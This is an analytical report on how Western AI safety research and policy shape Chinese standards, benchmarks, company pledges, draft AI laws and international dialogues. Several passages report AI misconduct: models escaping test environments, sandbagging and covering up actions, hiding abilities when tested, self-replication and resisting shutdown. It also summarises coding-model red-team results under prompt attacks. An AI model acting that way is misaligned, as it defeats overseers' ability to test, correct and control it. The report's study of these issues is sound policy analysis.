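According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT illustrates the risk of AI self-awareness with two AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This is probably GibberLink, an early 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents switched to a faster sound-based code. If so, it is a poor example of self-awareness, because the programmers had told the agents to switch.

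#### Why loss of control ranks low

CAICT proposes to rank risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It would give high priority to severe and likely risks that already exist in current systems, but it gives no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be extremely severe, but CAICT gives it medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for this risk.

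Many Western researchers would also call such a loss of control unlikely in the near term, so CAICT's method is easier to criticise than its estimate. A technology's immaturity is one of the main reasons to think an accident with it is unlikely, so scoring maturity separately comes close to counting the same thing twice. It also lowers the ranking of the risks that take longest to prepare for. The ranking dates from eight months before the intrusion at Hugging Face. TC260's 2026 framework treats models that escape their tests as a present fault, which is hard to reconcile with a low rank for the whole subject, although CAICT was ranking AGI and not today's agents.

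The report also omits chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about its importance.

### The benchmark CAICT announced and the results it published

CAICT's report comparing Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks finds that they use similar methods, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Eleven weeks later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 with a new category called frontier safety. This is good evidence that CAICT took up foreign concerns, because it had just described these topics as a foreign emphasis. However, the first version, from 2024, already included related topics, which ChinAI translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity".

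The table sets the four frontier topics beside the nearest Western tests.

| CAICT's topic | Nearest Western tests | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in dangerous domains | Whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks | Closely, if CAICT tests the same domains |
| Deception | Whether a model hides its abilities or its aims from testers | Closely in name |
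| Loss of control | Whether a model can copy itself, resist shutdown or get round its operators' limits | Partly; Western testers usually divide this into several abilities |
| Self-awareness | Whether a model can tell that it is an AI and that someone is testing it | Loosely; the Western test needs no claim about a mind |

Western developers also test whether models can automate AI research, which is not among these four topics. Version 2.0 also adds two other categories, one on safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport, and one on agents and the platforms they run on.

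CAICT has published much less than it has announced. Its first results for 2026 concerned agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would systematically test the frontier topics and publish the results.

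Companies also decide whether to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains that companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that wants a certificate has little reason to volunteer for a test of deception. The tests Ding highlights from the announcement include those for coding models, smartphones and development platforms, which all have an obvious market.

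#### Fifteen coding models

The most informative results so far come from 2025, when CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", its safest class. Non-experts who asked for attack code got a working program in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

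This test resembles Western studies of *uplift*, the extra ability that a model gives someone with bad intentions. Measuring uplift properly also requires knowing how often the same people would succeed without the model, and Concordia AI reports no such comparison. The results are still serious, and they cover models from China's leading developers. But CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so a company choosing a coding model can't easily use them to avoid the two in the high-risk class.

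Ding had earlier concluded that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking, because its 2025 updates seemed to cover little besides hallucination. He corrected himself after finding the coding results. Even a specialist who follows these tests closely can miss some of what CAICT publishes, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that it hasn't published something.

CAICT sometimes uses the same methods as Western testers to look for different problems. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. Western safety researchers read such text for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone, but CAICT and Ant checked it for sensitive content. They found some in 6% of cases and called this a new kind of "content security risk". Under Chinese content rules, sensitive content in the reasoning is a problem for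 the developer even if the answer that follows is acceptable.

### A working group and eight standards

On 20 March 2026 TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, WG9. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled it along with quantum computing and other fields. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. His four deputies are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT/CC, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. People from the organisations that issue warnings and run tests therefore now help lead the drafting of standards too.

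The arrangement also makes it easier for foreign research to reach the group, since Zhou's laboratory and Wei's think tank already use such research. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Recognition would work only if the tests measured the same thing. That seems achievable for cyber misuse, but before recognising each other's tests for "self-awareness", CAICT and a Western institute would have to agree on what it is.

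TC260's priorities for 2026 include "guardrails", controls that limit what a model can take in, say or do. The committee had already drafted a map of 24 existing and future standards in January 2025, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes. The map included a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear at the time whether anyone was working on the guide. It also listed future standards on alignment, risk assessment and agents. The industry ministry set up a rival committee in December 2024, which planned to finish its own standards in two to three years.

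#### The agent report

In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on autonomous agents. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, identifies 11 threats across them and proposes countermeasures for each. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the main concerns are practical ones, such as leaked data, tools used without permission and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

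Much of this has counterparts abroad, but the overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, much weaker than the four verbs that TC260 took from Biden's executive order. OWASP's December 2025 list of ten risks for agents includes tool misuse, poisoned memory and cascading failures. The drafters could easily have used it, since CAICT already relied on OWASP's earlier list. But anyone who analyzes how an agent works will find roughly the same components and think of similar attacks. Researchers in China and the West had been describing agents in terms of planning, memory and action since 2023.

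TC260 proposes eight new standards and wants six of them within one to two years. A general security framework for agents heads the list of six, so Concordia AI expects it to come first. Other proposed standards cover testing, connections between agents, groups of agents that work together and the classification of agents by use. In China, a standard binds companies only if the state makes it mandatory or a regulation relies on it. Concordia AI's newsletter does not describe any of the eight as mandatory.

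One Chinese industry standard in preparation covers the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data. The American company Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and Chinese developers use it too. Work on the standard was already under way when OpenClaw became popular. Its drafters have to read Anthropic's technical documents, regardless of the ministry's view of Claude Code. This kind of use of Western work is easy to overlook because it comes with the technology rather than from a debate about risk.

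### Company pledges

Foreign governments and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance have both asked AI companies for voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies eventually signed the promises made to governments at Seoul in May 2024. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. The right-hand column below follows Concordia AI's summary of the Chinese text.

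| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Industry alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before training and release | Identify and reduce risks throughout development |
| Testing | Test models inside the company and with outsiders | Carry out rigorous tests, including simulated attacks |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | No equivalent |
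| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep it below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and enough resources | Give resources to dedicated safety teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Protect data, software and hardware |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and share more with governments | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
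| Research | Keep improving the ability to meet the commitments | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) judges that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those from Seoul. Concordia AI also sees similarities but notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds. This difference matters more than the number of matching commitments suggests, because the two Seoul promises without a Chinese equivalent are the only ones that could force a company to abandon a model it knew to be dangerous.

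The alliance may have left thresholds out because it wanted many signatures, or because Chinese companies had no agreed way to measure such risks at the time. The idea was already familiar. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies are built around thresholds, so CAICT was recommending documents that went further than the pledge it was following up. This is one of the clearest cases of uptake outside the research literature, because a state think tank cited the policies by name in a working request to companies.

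At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA presented a slightly longer version with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. AI Frontiers doesn't give a reason, and the missing signature does not show that DeepSeek had changed its safety practices.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is hard to judge from outside. In 2025 AI Frontiers wrote that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. One of the three, Z.AI, has since helped to write the 2026 framework for open-weight models and released GLM-5.3 in stages. Both steps came more than two years after Seoul. The framework is also general guidance, whereas under the Seoul commitments each company was to publish thresholds for its own models.

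In early February 2026, before OpenClaw became a national concern, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety, again through the alliance. AI Safety in China mentions no reporting deadline like the one CAICT set in 2025. The alliance soon had a more practical way to put pressure on companies, because most ordinary users ran OpenClaw on a few large cloud services. It began to collect good practices from those providers and test their security, and will learn more about their conduct this way than from signed commitments.

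## How academics and think tanks carry foreign ideas to officials and draft laws

Standards committees and state testers mostly fill in the details of policies others have already chosen. Foreign ideas can have more effect earlier, while scholars, journalists and companies are still arguing about what the problem is.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The process usually starts with a change in the world, such as a new technology or a public scandal. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities then shape how officials understand the change and which responses they will consider. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists propose solutions and criticise each other's. Finally, ministries and party bodies write the rules. Proposals often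 move back and forth between the layers.

Foreign ideas mostly enter through academics and think tanks. Scholars can debate AI regulation more freely than most political subjects because it is new and technical, and ministries have not spent decades defending their interests in it. Xi also seemed to leave the details to others, since state media did not describe him as directing the early AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China knew how to control online content but had little expertise in AI, so it consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, and asks some of them to draft passages. An adviser who has read an American report can put an idea from it into a Chinese rule even if no official has seen the report.

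### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the terms and requirements in finished regulations back to their sources. One of its cases is the 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video.

The American word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. The first article on deepfakes in Chinese state media, in August 2018, was about an American military research project to detect fake videos. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video went viral. *Beijing Youth Daily*'s coverage of the scandal cited an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment. One researcher found that almost every early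 state-media article on deepfakes cited American research.

Chinese lawmakers responded within two months by proposing to ban the use of information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The CAC also asked the industry alliance under CAICT to study deepfakes. In November 2019, after a popular face-swapping app had caused another outcry, the CAC issued its first rules on labelling fake audio and video. A year later the party's Central Committee listed deepfakes among the subjects that needed regulation.

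In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The report reviewed American and European bills on deepfakes and urged governments not to rush. Chinese state media had never used the new term before, but in January 2022 it appeared in the title of the CAC's draft. Sheehan could not establish how the term got there. Tencent may have had mixed feelings about the draft, because the regulator also adopted a much broader definition, covering text generation and image enhancement as well as face swaps.

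American research helped Chinese writers describe the problem, and a Chinese company gave the problem its official name. There is less evidence that the regulation's requirements came from abroad. A reporter's citation shows only what reporters were reading, and a Chinese video prompted lawmakers to act.

Sheehan suggests a possible foreign model for only one major requirement, the algorithm registry, in which companies must describe algorithms that can influence public opinion. While the CAC was consulting on its 2021 rules for recommendation algorithms, an expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Both systems give a basic description of each algorithm and sometimes of its training data. If the CAC used this directory as a model, it changed it a great deal. New York's directory lets citizens check on their government, while the Chinese registry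 covers companies and gives the state far more information than the public can see.

The CAC may not have needed a foreign model for its algorithm registry. Chinese authorities have long kept registries of many things, from construction projects to published books. In 2016, the Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu.

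A foreign idea is even harder to recognise after several Chinese authors have used it. The 2021 rules also protect delivery workers whose schedules are controlled by algorithms. Advisers told Sheehan that a magazine exposé prompted this provision. The exposé drew on the work of Chinese sociologists, who often cited American academics such as Nick Seaver. This link isn't apparent from the regulation, and the sociologists would probably have noticed the riders' exhaustion without reading Seaver.

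Sheehan starts from existing rules, so he finds ideas that succeeded but can't show how many other proposals officials ignored. This limitation matters for the more recent proposals on extreme AI risks, because most have not become law.

### A lecture to the Politburo

A few academics speak directly to the top leadership. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the official summary was unusually specific about safety. It called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, and referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before.

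It is unclear how much of this came from Zheng. He is an expert in computer vision and had rarely discussed large AI models in public. That July, he devoted one slide of a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that he argued AI was showing an ability to improve itself. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

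Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have become interested in the subject after he was asked to lecture. Gao Wen's 2021 paper on self-improving AI also came after his Politburo lecture, which he gave in 2018.

TC260 warned in 2026 that self-improving AI may exceed human "foresight and control". In translation at least, this is close to Zheng's wording from 2025. If the drafters took it from him, he was a much easier authority for them to follow than an American laboratory. But Zheng may have been using an expression already common among Chinese experts.

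### Proposals from Tongji University

Most scholars do not lecture the Politburo, so they publish where officials may see their work. On 5 February 2025, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal managed by *People's Daily*. He argued that China should treat existential risk from AI as a national security issue, and warned against using opaque AI systems in critical decision-making, such as nuclear command.

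Lu divided the dangers into defects in the technology, misuse or irresponsible deployment, and society's failure to respond. Concordia AI thinks this echoes the International AI Safety Report, which has separate categories for malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. The full report came out only a week before Lu's essay, but he could have read the May 2024 interim edition, which used the same categories. The similarity is modest evidence that he drew on the report, since the categories are broad and society's failure to respond only loosely matches systemic risks.

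He was more open about a foreign model when he proposed a body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, mentioning the US AI Safety Institute as a possible example. Days later, China's counterpart, CnAISDA, debuted in Paris. His essay came too late to have caused this, so he was probably writing down an idea already circulating in Beijing and Shanghai.

In a paper that AI Safety in China summarised in spring 2026, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, analyse how the United States and the European Union regulate open-source AI and then make recommendations for China. They think regulation is not urgent yet but could become so if capabilities suddenly improve. They also think China lacks good ways to assess the risks of open models, track how far they spread and detect back doors in foreign ones.

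Liao and Zhang want a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, with members from industry, government and the safety field. They would place models in three tiers by capability and potential spread. The top tier is for highly capable models that could do serious harm if misused. A developer can limit a model's spread only before publishing it, so the centre would have to predict that spread in advance. The worry about foreign back doors is also slightly odd, given that Chinese companies make many of the leading open models.

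In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry used foreign examples differently, citing other countries' investment in biosecurity as a reason for China to invest more. This fits the mechanism that Shipan and Volden call competition. The researchers warned that AI could help people design toxins or make a pathogen spread more effectively. Chinese rules had until then done little to address the combination of AI and biology. They also proposed registering the institutions and people that work with dangerous biological technologies. One of the researchers, Xu Ye, had helped draft several of China's Five-Year Plans.

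Sheehan offered a tentative explanation for this in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast from May 2026. He said Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them, so they see bioweapons as an obvious example of AI risk, while Chinese leaders worry more about the American state. Both other speakers called this a bad take. One of them, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz, replied that the party intensely fears outside threats and constantly plans for the worst. He thought Chinese officials had simply doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do. If he is right, better evidence about what models can do might change their minds, and Western test results would be more useful to Chinese advisers than Western arguments about terrorism.

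### Three draft laws and the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law. Three groups of scholars have since published proposals, none of which is an official draft. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by Zhou Hui, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023 and the third in March 2025. Scholars centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published theirs in 2024. A group at Nanjing University published a much shorter "basic law" on 9 April 2026.

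The EU AI Act of 2024 covers most uses of AI in a single law. Chinese analysts followed the European debates from early on and had hoped to learn from the Act before China wrote its first rules. But the EU was slow, and the CAC went ahead with separate regulations for separate technologies. A comprehensive law would bring China closer to the European approach.

The right-hand column of this table follows summaries of the three proposals in Concordia AI's newsletter.

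| Subject | EU AI Act | Chinese proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One long and detailed law | CASS and CUPL: comprehensive laws of about 30 pages; Nanjing: 13 pages of principles |
| Banned uses | Include harmful manipulation, social scoring and some biometric surveillance | Nanjing: include terrorism, harm to national security, manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance |
| High-risk uses | Include critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and courts | Nanjing: many of the same fields, plus systems with a capacity for "social mobilization" that may cause systemic risk |
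| Control before use | Conformity checks, which many providers carry out themselves | CASS: licences for high-risk applications |
| Most capable models | Extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | CASS and CUPL, in 2026: monitoring, early warning and emergency response for extreme risks |
| Use by the state | Covers public authorities, but not military or national security uses | Nanjing: separate articles that restrict the state's use of AI |

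The Nanjing draft looks most like an adaptation of the Act. It bans some uses, regulates a list of high-risk ones, and gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users. Lawyers who had followed the European debate would almost certainly have had the Act in mind when writing this. But *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* mentions the Act only to note that the Nanjing draft is much less comprehensive, and does not report that the drafters cited the Act.

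Some of the Nanjing draft's content is clearly Chinese in origin. "Social mobilization" comes from the CAC's criteria for the algorithm registry, and the same passage mentions "deep synthesis", the term Tencent introduced to replace "deepfake". The articles restricting the state would be new to Chinese AI rules, which Sheehan observed in 2024 protect citizens from companies but not from the party-state. If officials use the draft, these articles are probably the most likely to be removed.

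The Nanjing group rejects the EU AI Act's level of detail. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law alongside three others, on risk, innovation and the public sector, with ministries supplying the details. The CASS group differs from the EU by proposing licences for high-risk applications. This would give the state more power over them than the EU's check, which a provider can often do itself.

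CASS's third version also protects whistleblowers, including people who report that a company has distorted its safety assessments. Concordia AI sees a similarity to draft legislation in California. The EU AI Act also extends European whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act, so the CASS scholars could have drawn on either or both.

#### How extreme risks entered the drafts

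In spring 2026 the CASS and CUPL groups both published articles that put much more emphasis on extreme risks. CASS listed ten changes planned for version 4.0 of its Model Law. One would require foundation model developers to monitor and assess risks to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. Another would extend these duties to agents. The CUPL scholars wrote that AI risks were shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and called for technical safety standards, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability.

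These are the concerns of Western frontier safety research, and European lawyers had already connected them with legal duties. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk. But the remedies CASS lists (monitoring, early warning and emergency response) nearly repeat the summary of the Politburo session a year earlier. The scholars seem to have applied a response Xi had already approved to a risk that foreign researchers had studied.

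The agreement between the two groups is also less impressive than it seems, because some of the same people probably worked on both drafts. CUPL had invited guest experts, many of whom also helped write the CASS law.

### The case against a law, and against the scholars' influence

In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive AI law. One said conditions were "not ripe", and the other said such a law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. This fits Chinese regulators' practice of issuing a narrow rule, seeing what goes wrong, and then replacing or extending it, which would be harder with a single statute. Nanjing's proposal would partly answer the objection, because ministries could change the details without returning to the legislature. But leaving more to ministries would also make the law less like the EU's.

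A broader objection is that scholars no longer have much effect on policy. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but the government had grown cautious and many of the debates had "limited influence on actual policymaking". It also said that the CAC was in no hurry to issue binding laws and kept its influence through TC260's annual framework.

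Since then, the CAC has become more active. It finalised a regulation on AI companions in April 2026. In May, it issued a policy on AI agents jointly with the economic planner and the industry ministry. According to The Standard, the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve how they detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour by agents. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is also being drafted.

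None of this shows that scholars were responsible. The final companion rules are easier for industry to follow than the draft was. For example, the final version drops the requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal, although companies must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This suggests that companies' objections mattered at least as much as academic advice.

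Sheehan's more recent impressions support the view that the scholars' influence is modest. In 2025 he asked people involved in TC260's framework about its new passages on frontier safety. They said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. He also suggests that Beijing governs new technologies in phases, first controlling their effect on speech, then promoting them throughout the economy, and only later dealing with the wider social effects. In May 2026 he thought AI was just entering the third phase. If he is right, the quiet period that Geopolitechs described may have been temporary.

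The objection is therefore strongest for the draft laws. It is weaker for standards, because researchers such as Zhou Bowen help to write them.

### Officials respond to American AI

By September 2026, officials were also commenting directly on Western developments. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about models that escape test environments. The warning added urgency more than a new principle, because the May policy had already required developers to be able to stop an agent.

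The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more interested in who controlled the most capable models. In an April 2025 essay, he wrote only one paragraph on AI, complaining that advanced countries were trying to stop others from catching up. On 13 September 2026, he published an article on AI risks in the CAC's magazine. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. These models could help people find software flaws and develop malware faster. Chen did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

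This helps show how seriously Chinese officials took Mythos, a question Sheehan had left open in May. Some of his contacts had told him that officials considered it just another cyber problem, while others said officials were badly shaken. Chen clearly took it seriously, but as a threat from abroad. On the same podcast, host Jordan Schneider raised the risk that Chinese laboratories would soon build similar models and that criminals might then use them inside China.

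Chen began with threats to political and ideological security, not cyberattacks. These threats included AI-generated rumours and "cognitive warfare" by "hostile forces". Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also warned that countries ahead in AI might monopolise standards and build closed systems. Lu Chuanying had wanted existential risk on the national security agenda, and Chen's article shows that it would have to compete with these concerns there.

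Business Standard points out that Chen did not mention the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. The omission is weak evidence that he rejected them, because Amodei's essay on slowing frontier development came out only the day before Chen's article, and a minister's article is normally finished well before it appears.

The foreign ministry did have to respond two days later, when reporters asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the American warnings. ETV Bharat lists several from that month. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress "should be slower".

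Guo agreed that governments should strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", but did not endorse a slowdown. He said no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should play the main role. China had long held this position, and the American warnings gave him a new reason to repeat it.

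## How international dialogues, joint reports and intermediaries carry ideas in both directions

Guo was answering warnings that Americans had written mainly for other Americans. Chinese experts also help write some of the international texts on AI risk, which makes it harder to tell who borrowed what.

Chinese and foreign co-authors decide together what a joint text will say, whereas a Chinese author citing a foreign paper decides only how to use it. A Chinese adviser on an international report can propose a sentence, add a Chinese study or object to a claim, and can later quote the result at home as an international consensus. If a Chinese standard then repeats the sentence, it looks as if China has adopted a foreign idea, although a Chinese scientist may have approved or suggested the wording. Only the drafts would show who contributed what, and they are not usually public.

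A recent example is the idea of societal resilience to harm from AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international list of research priorities, makes it a fourth main area of research. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of the list's three lead writers, with Casper and Mindermann. He also coauthored the Chinese framework for open-weight models, which adds societal resilience as a fourth dimension of risk, and Stephen Casper commented on that framework. A reader who compared only the texts would miss these links and might conclude that the Chinese framework had taken up an international idea. Western researchers had written about resilience before either text appeared, so the idea itself probably came from outside China, but its inclusion in these two documents was joint work.

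### Joint reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, after which Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of what scientists know about advanced AI and its risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese participation in the first full edition. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its expert advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. Of the four, Ng probably had the most influence on the wording, since advisers mostly comment on others' drafts. She also contributed to the 2026 edition.

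Three weeks after that edition came out, two research assistants at a Fudan University centre for AI governance summarised it in Chinese on WeChat. Their short English notice, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), credits Bengio and more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. It mentions the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, but no Chinese contributor. A Chinese student who read the notice would probably think the report was foreign.

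The clearest Chinese uses of the report are in two unofficial texts. The Shanghai framework's project page defines loss of control almost identically, and Lu Chuanying's essay may have taken its three categories from the report. The official text that comes closest to using it is TC260's 2026 framework, whose drafters warn that safety evaluations are less reliable when models can recognise a test. Bengio's group had made the same point seven months earlier, but several laboratories had published evidence for it by then, and the drafters could have read about any of that work in the news.

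The Singapore Consensus began in April 2025, when Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They chose three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Zhang and Xue Lan helped plan the meeting. The Chinese role was larger at the second meeting, in May 2026. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Xue, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Another 14 contributors were affiliated with Chinese universities, institutes and companies, including four people from Shanghai AI Lab, two from CAICT and Pan Xudong, from the Fudan team that studied self-replication.

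The foreign contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. Another worked at Palisade Research, whose shutdown tests are the likely source of a claim in TC260's 2026 framework. None worked for the American government. All the contributors took part as individuals, so CAICT is not bound by anything its two researchers agreed to.

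The Singapore paper records agreement on research, not on rules. One of its priorities is to test open models before release by retraining them to cause harm. Another is to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities or conceal its misalignment. That pairing may help to explain an awkward sentence in Box One of TC260's framework, published two months later, which combines models that deliberately do badly in tests with models that cover up what they have done. Zhou, who chairs TC260's safety working group, was on the paper's steering committee, so the drafters could easily have learned of it. But concealing misalignment is not quite the same as covering up an action, so the resemblance is too loose to establish a source, and TC260 credited what seems to be news coverage.

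### Statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings of senior scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and the West. Andrew Yao is one of the main conveners. After the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants listed red lines for AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval, seeking power and deceiving their developers.

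TC260's first framework came out six months after the Beijing meeting and, like the statement from that meeting, mentions self-replication and power-seeking. The statement is a plausible source, because the framework's drafters could read it as the work of respected Chinese scientists. However, they added self-awareness, which is not one of the Beijing red lines, and their wording is weaker evidence of borrowing from the statement than the four verbs are of borrowing from Biden's executive order.

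A February 2025 document, which CnAISDA shared at an event in Paris, has a stronger connection to the dialogues. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines". Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao works, hosted the event, and both men had signed IDAIS statements. The English version proposes to "establish" the consensus, while the Chinese version proposes to establish it *further* (进一步), which implies that scientists had already agreed on something. The dialogues are the obvious source of that agreement, though the document doesn't name them.

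The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. Those who signed the resulting statement included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Dan Hendrycks, Yao, Xue, Tse, the former diplomat Fu Ying and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab. They asked frontier developers to give assurances of safety, governments to commit to verifiable red lines, and funders to invest in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noticed a change of tone from earlier statements, which had mostly put the dangers in the future. The signatories now wrote that some current systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts at control.

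Chinese officials did not adopt the demand for verifiable red lines that week. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released a few days later, calls for risk assessments, emergency response, a global framework for sharing information on threats, and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise. Concordia AI's list of its safety provisions does not include red lines. In 2026 TC260 treated disobedient models as a present problem, as the Shanghai signatories had a year earlier, but by then the Hugging Face intrusion had given it a better reason to do so.

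Fu and Bengio disagreed in public five months before they both signed the Shanghai statement. Bengio had warned that open release of ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. Fu replied in a newspaper article in February that open models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems. None of the statement's three demands settles this disagreement. Signatories leave out what they can't agree on, so joint statements make the two communities look closer than they are.

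The World Internet Conference offers a more direct route to Chinese regulators, since the CAC co-hosts its annual summit. Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh jointly led a report for its programme on AI safety and governance, so a Western specialist in existential risk helped write something that CAC officials were likely to receive. It is unclear whether they used it, and there is no clear trace of the report in the TC260 passages on loss of control.

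### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA's founders had seen foreign governments create safety institutes and wanted a place in the same discussions. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July, the Third Plenum promised AI safety oversight. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the Chinese safety institute, and some claimed on their websites to represent one. In September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide with an early version of CnAISDA's name.

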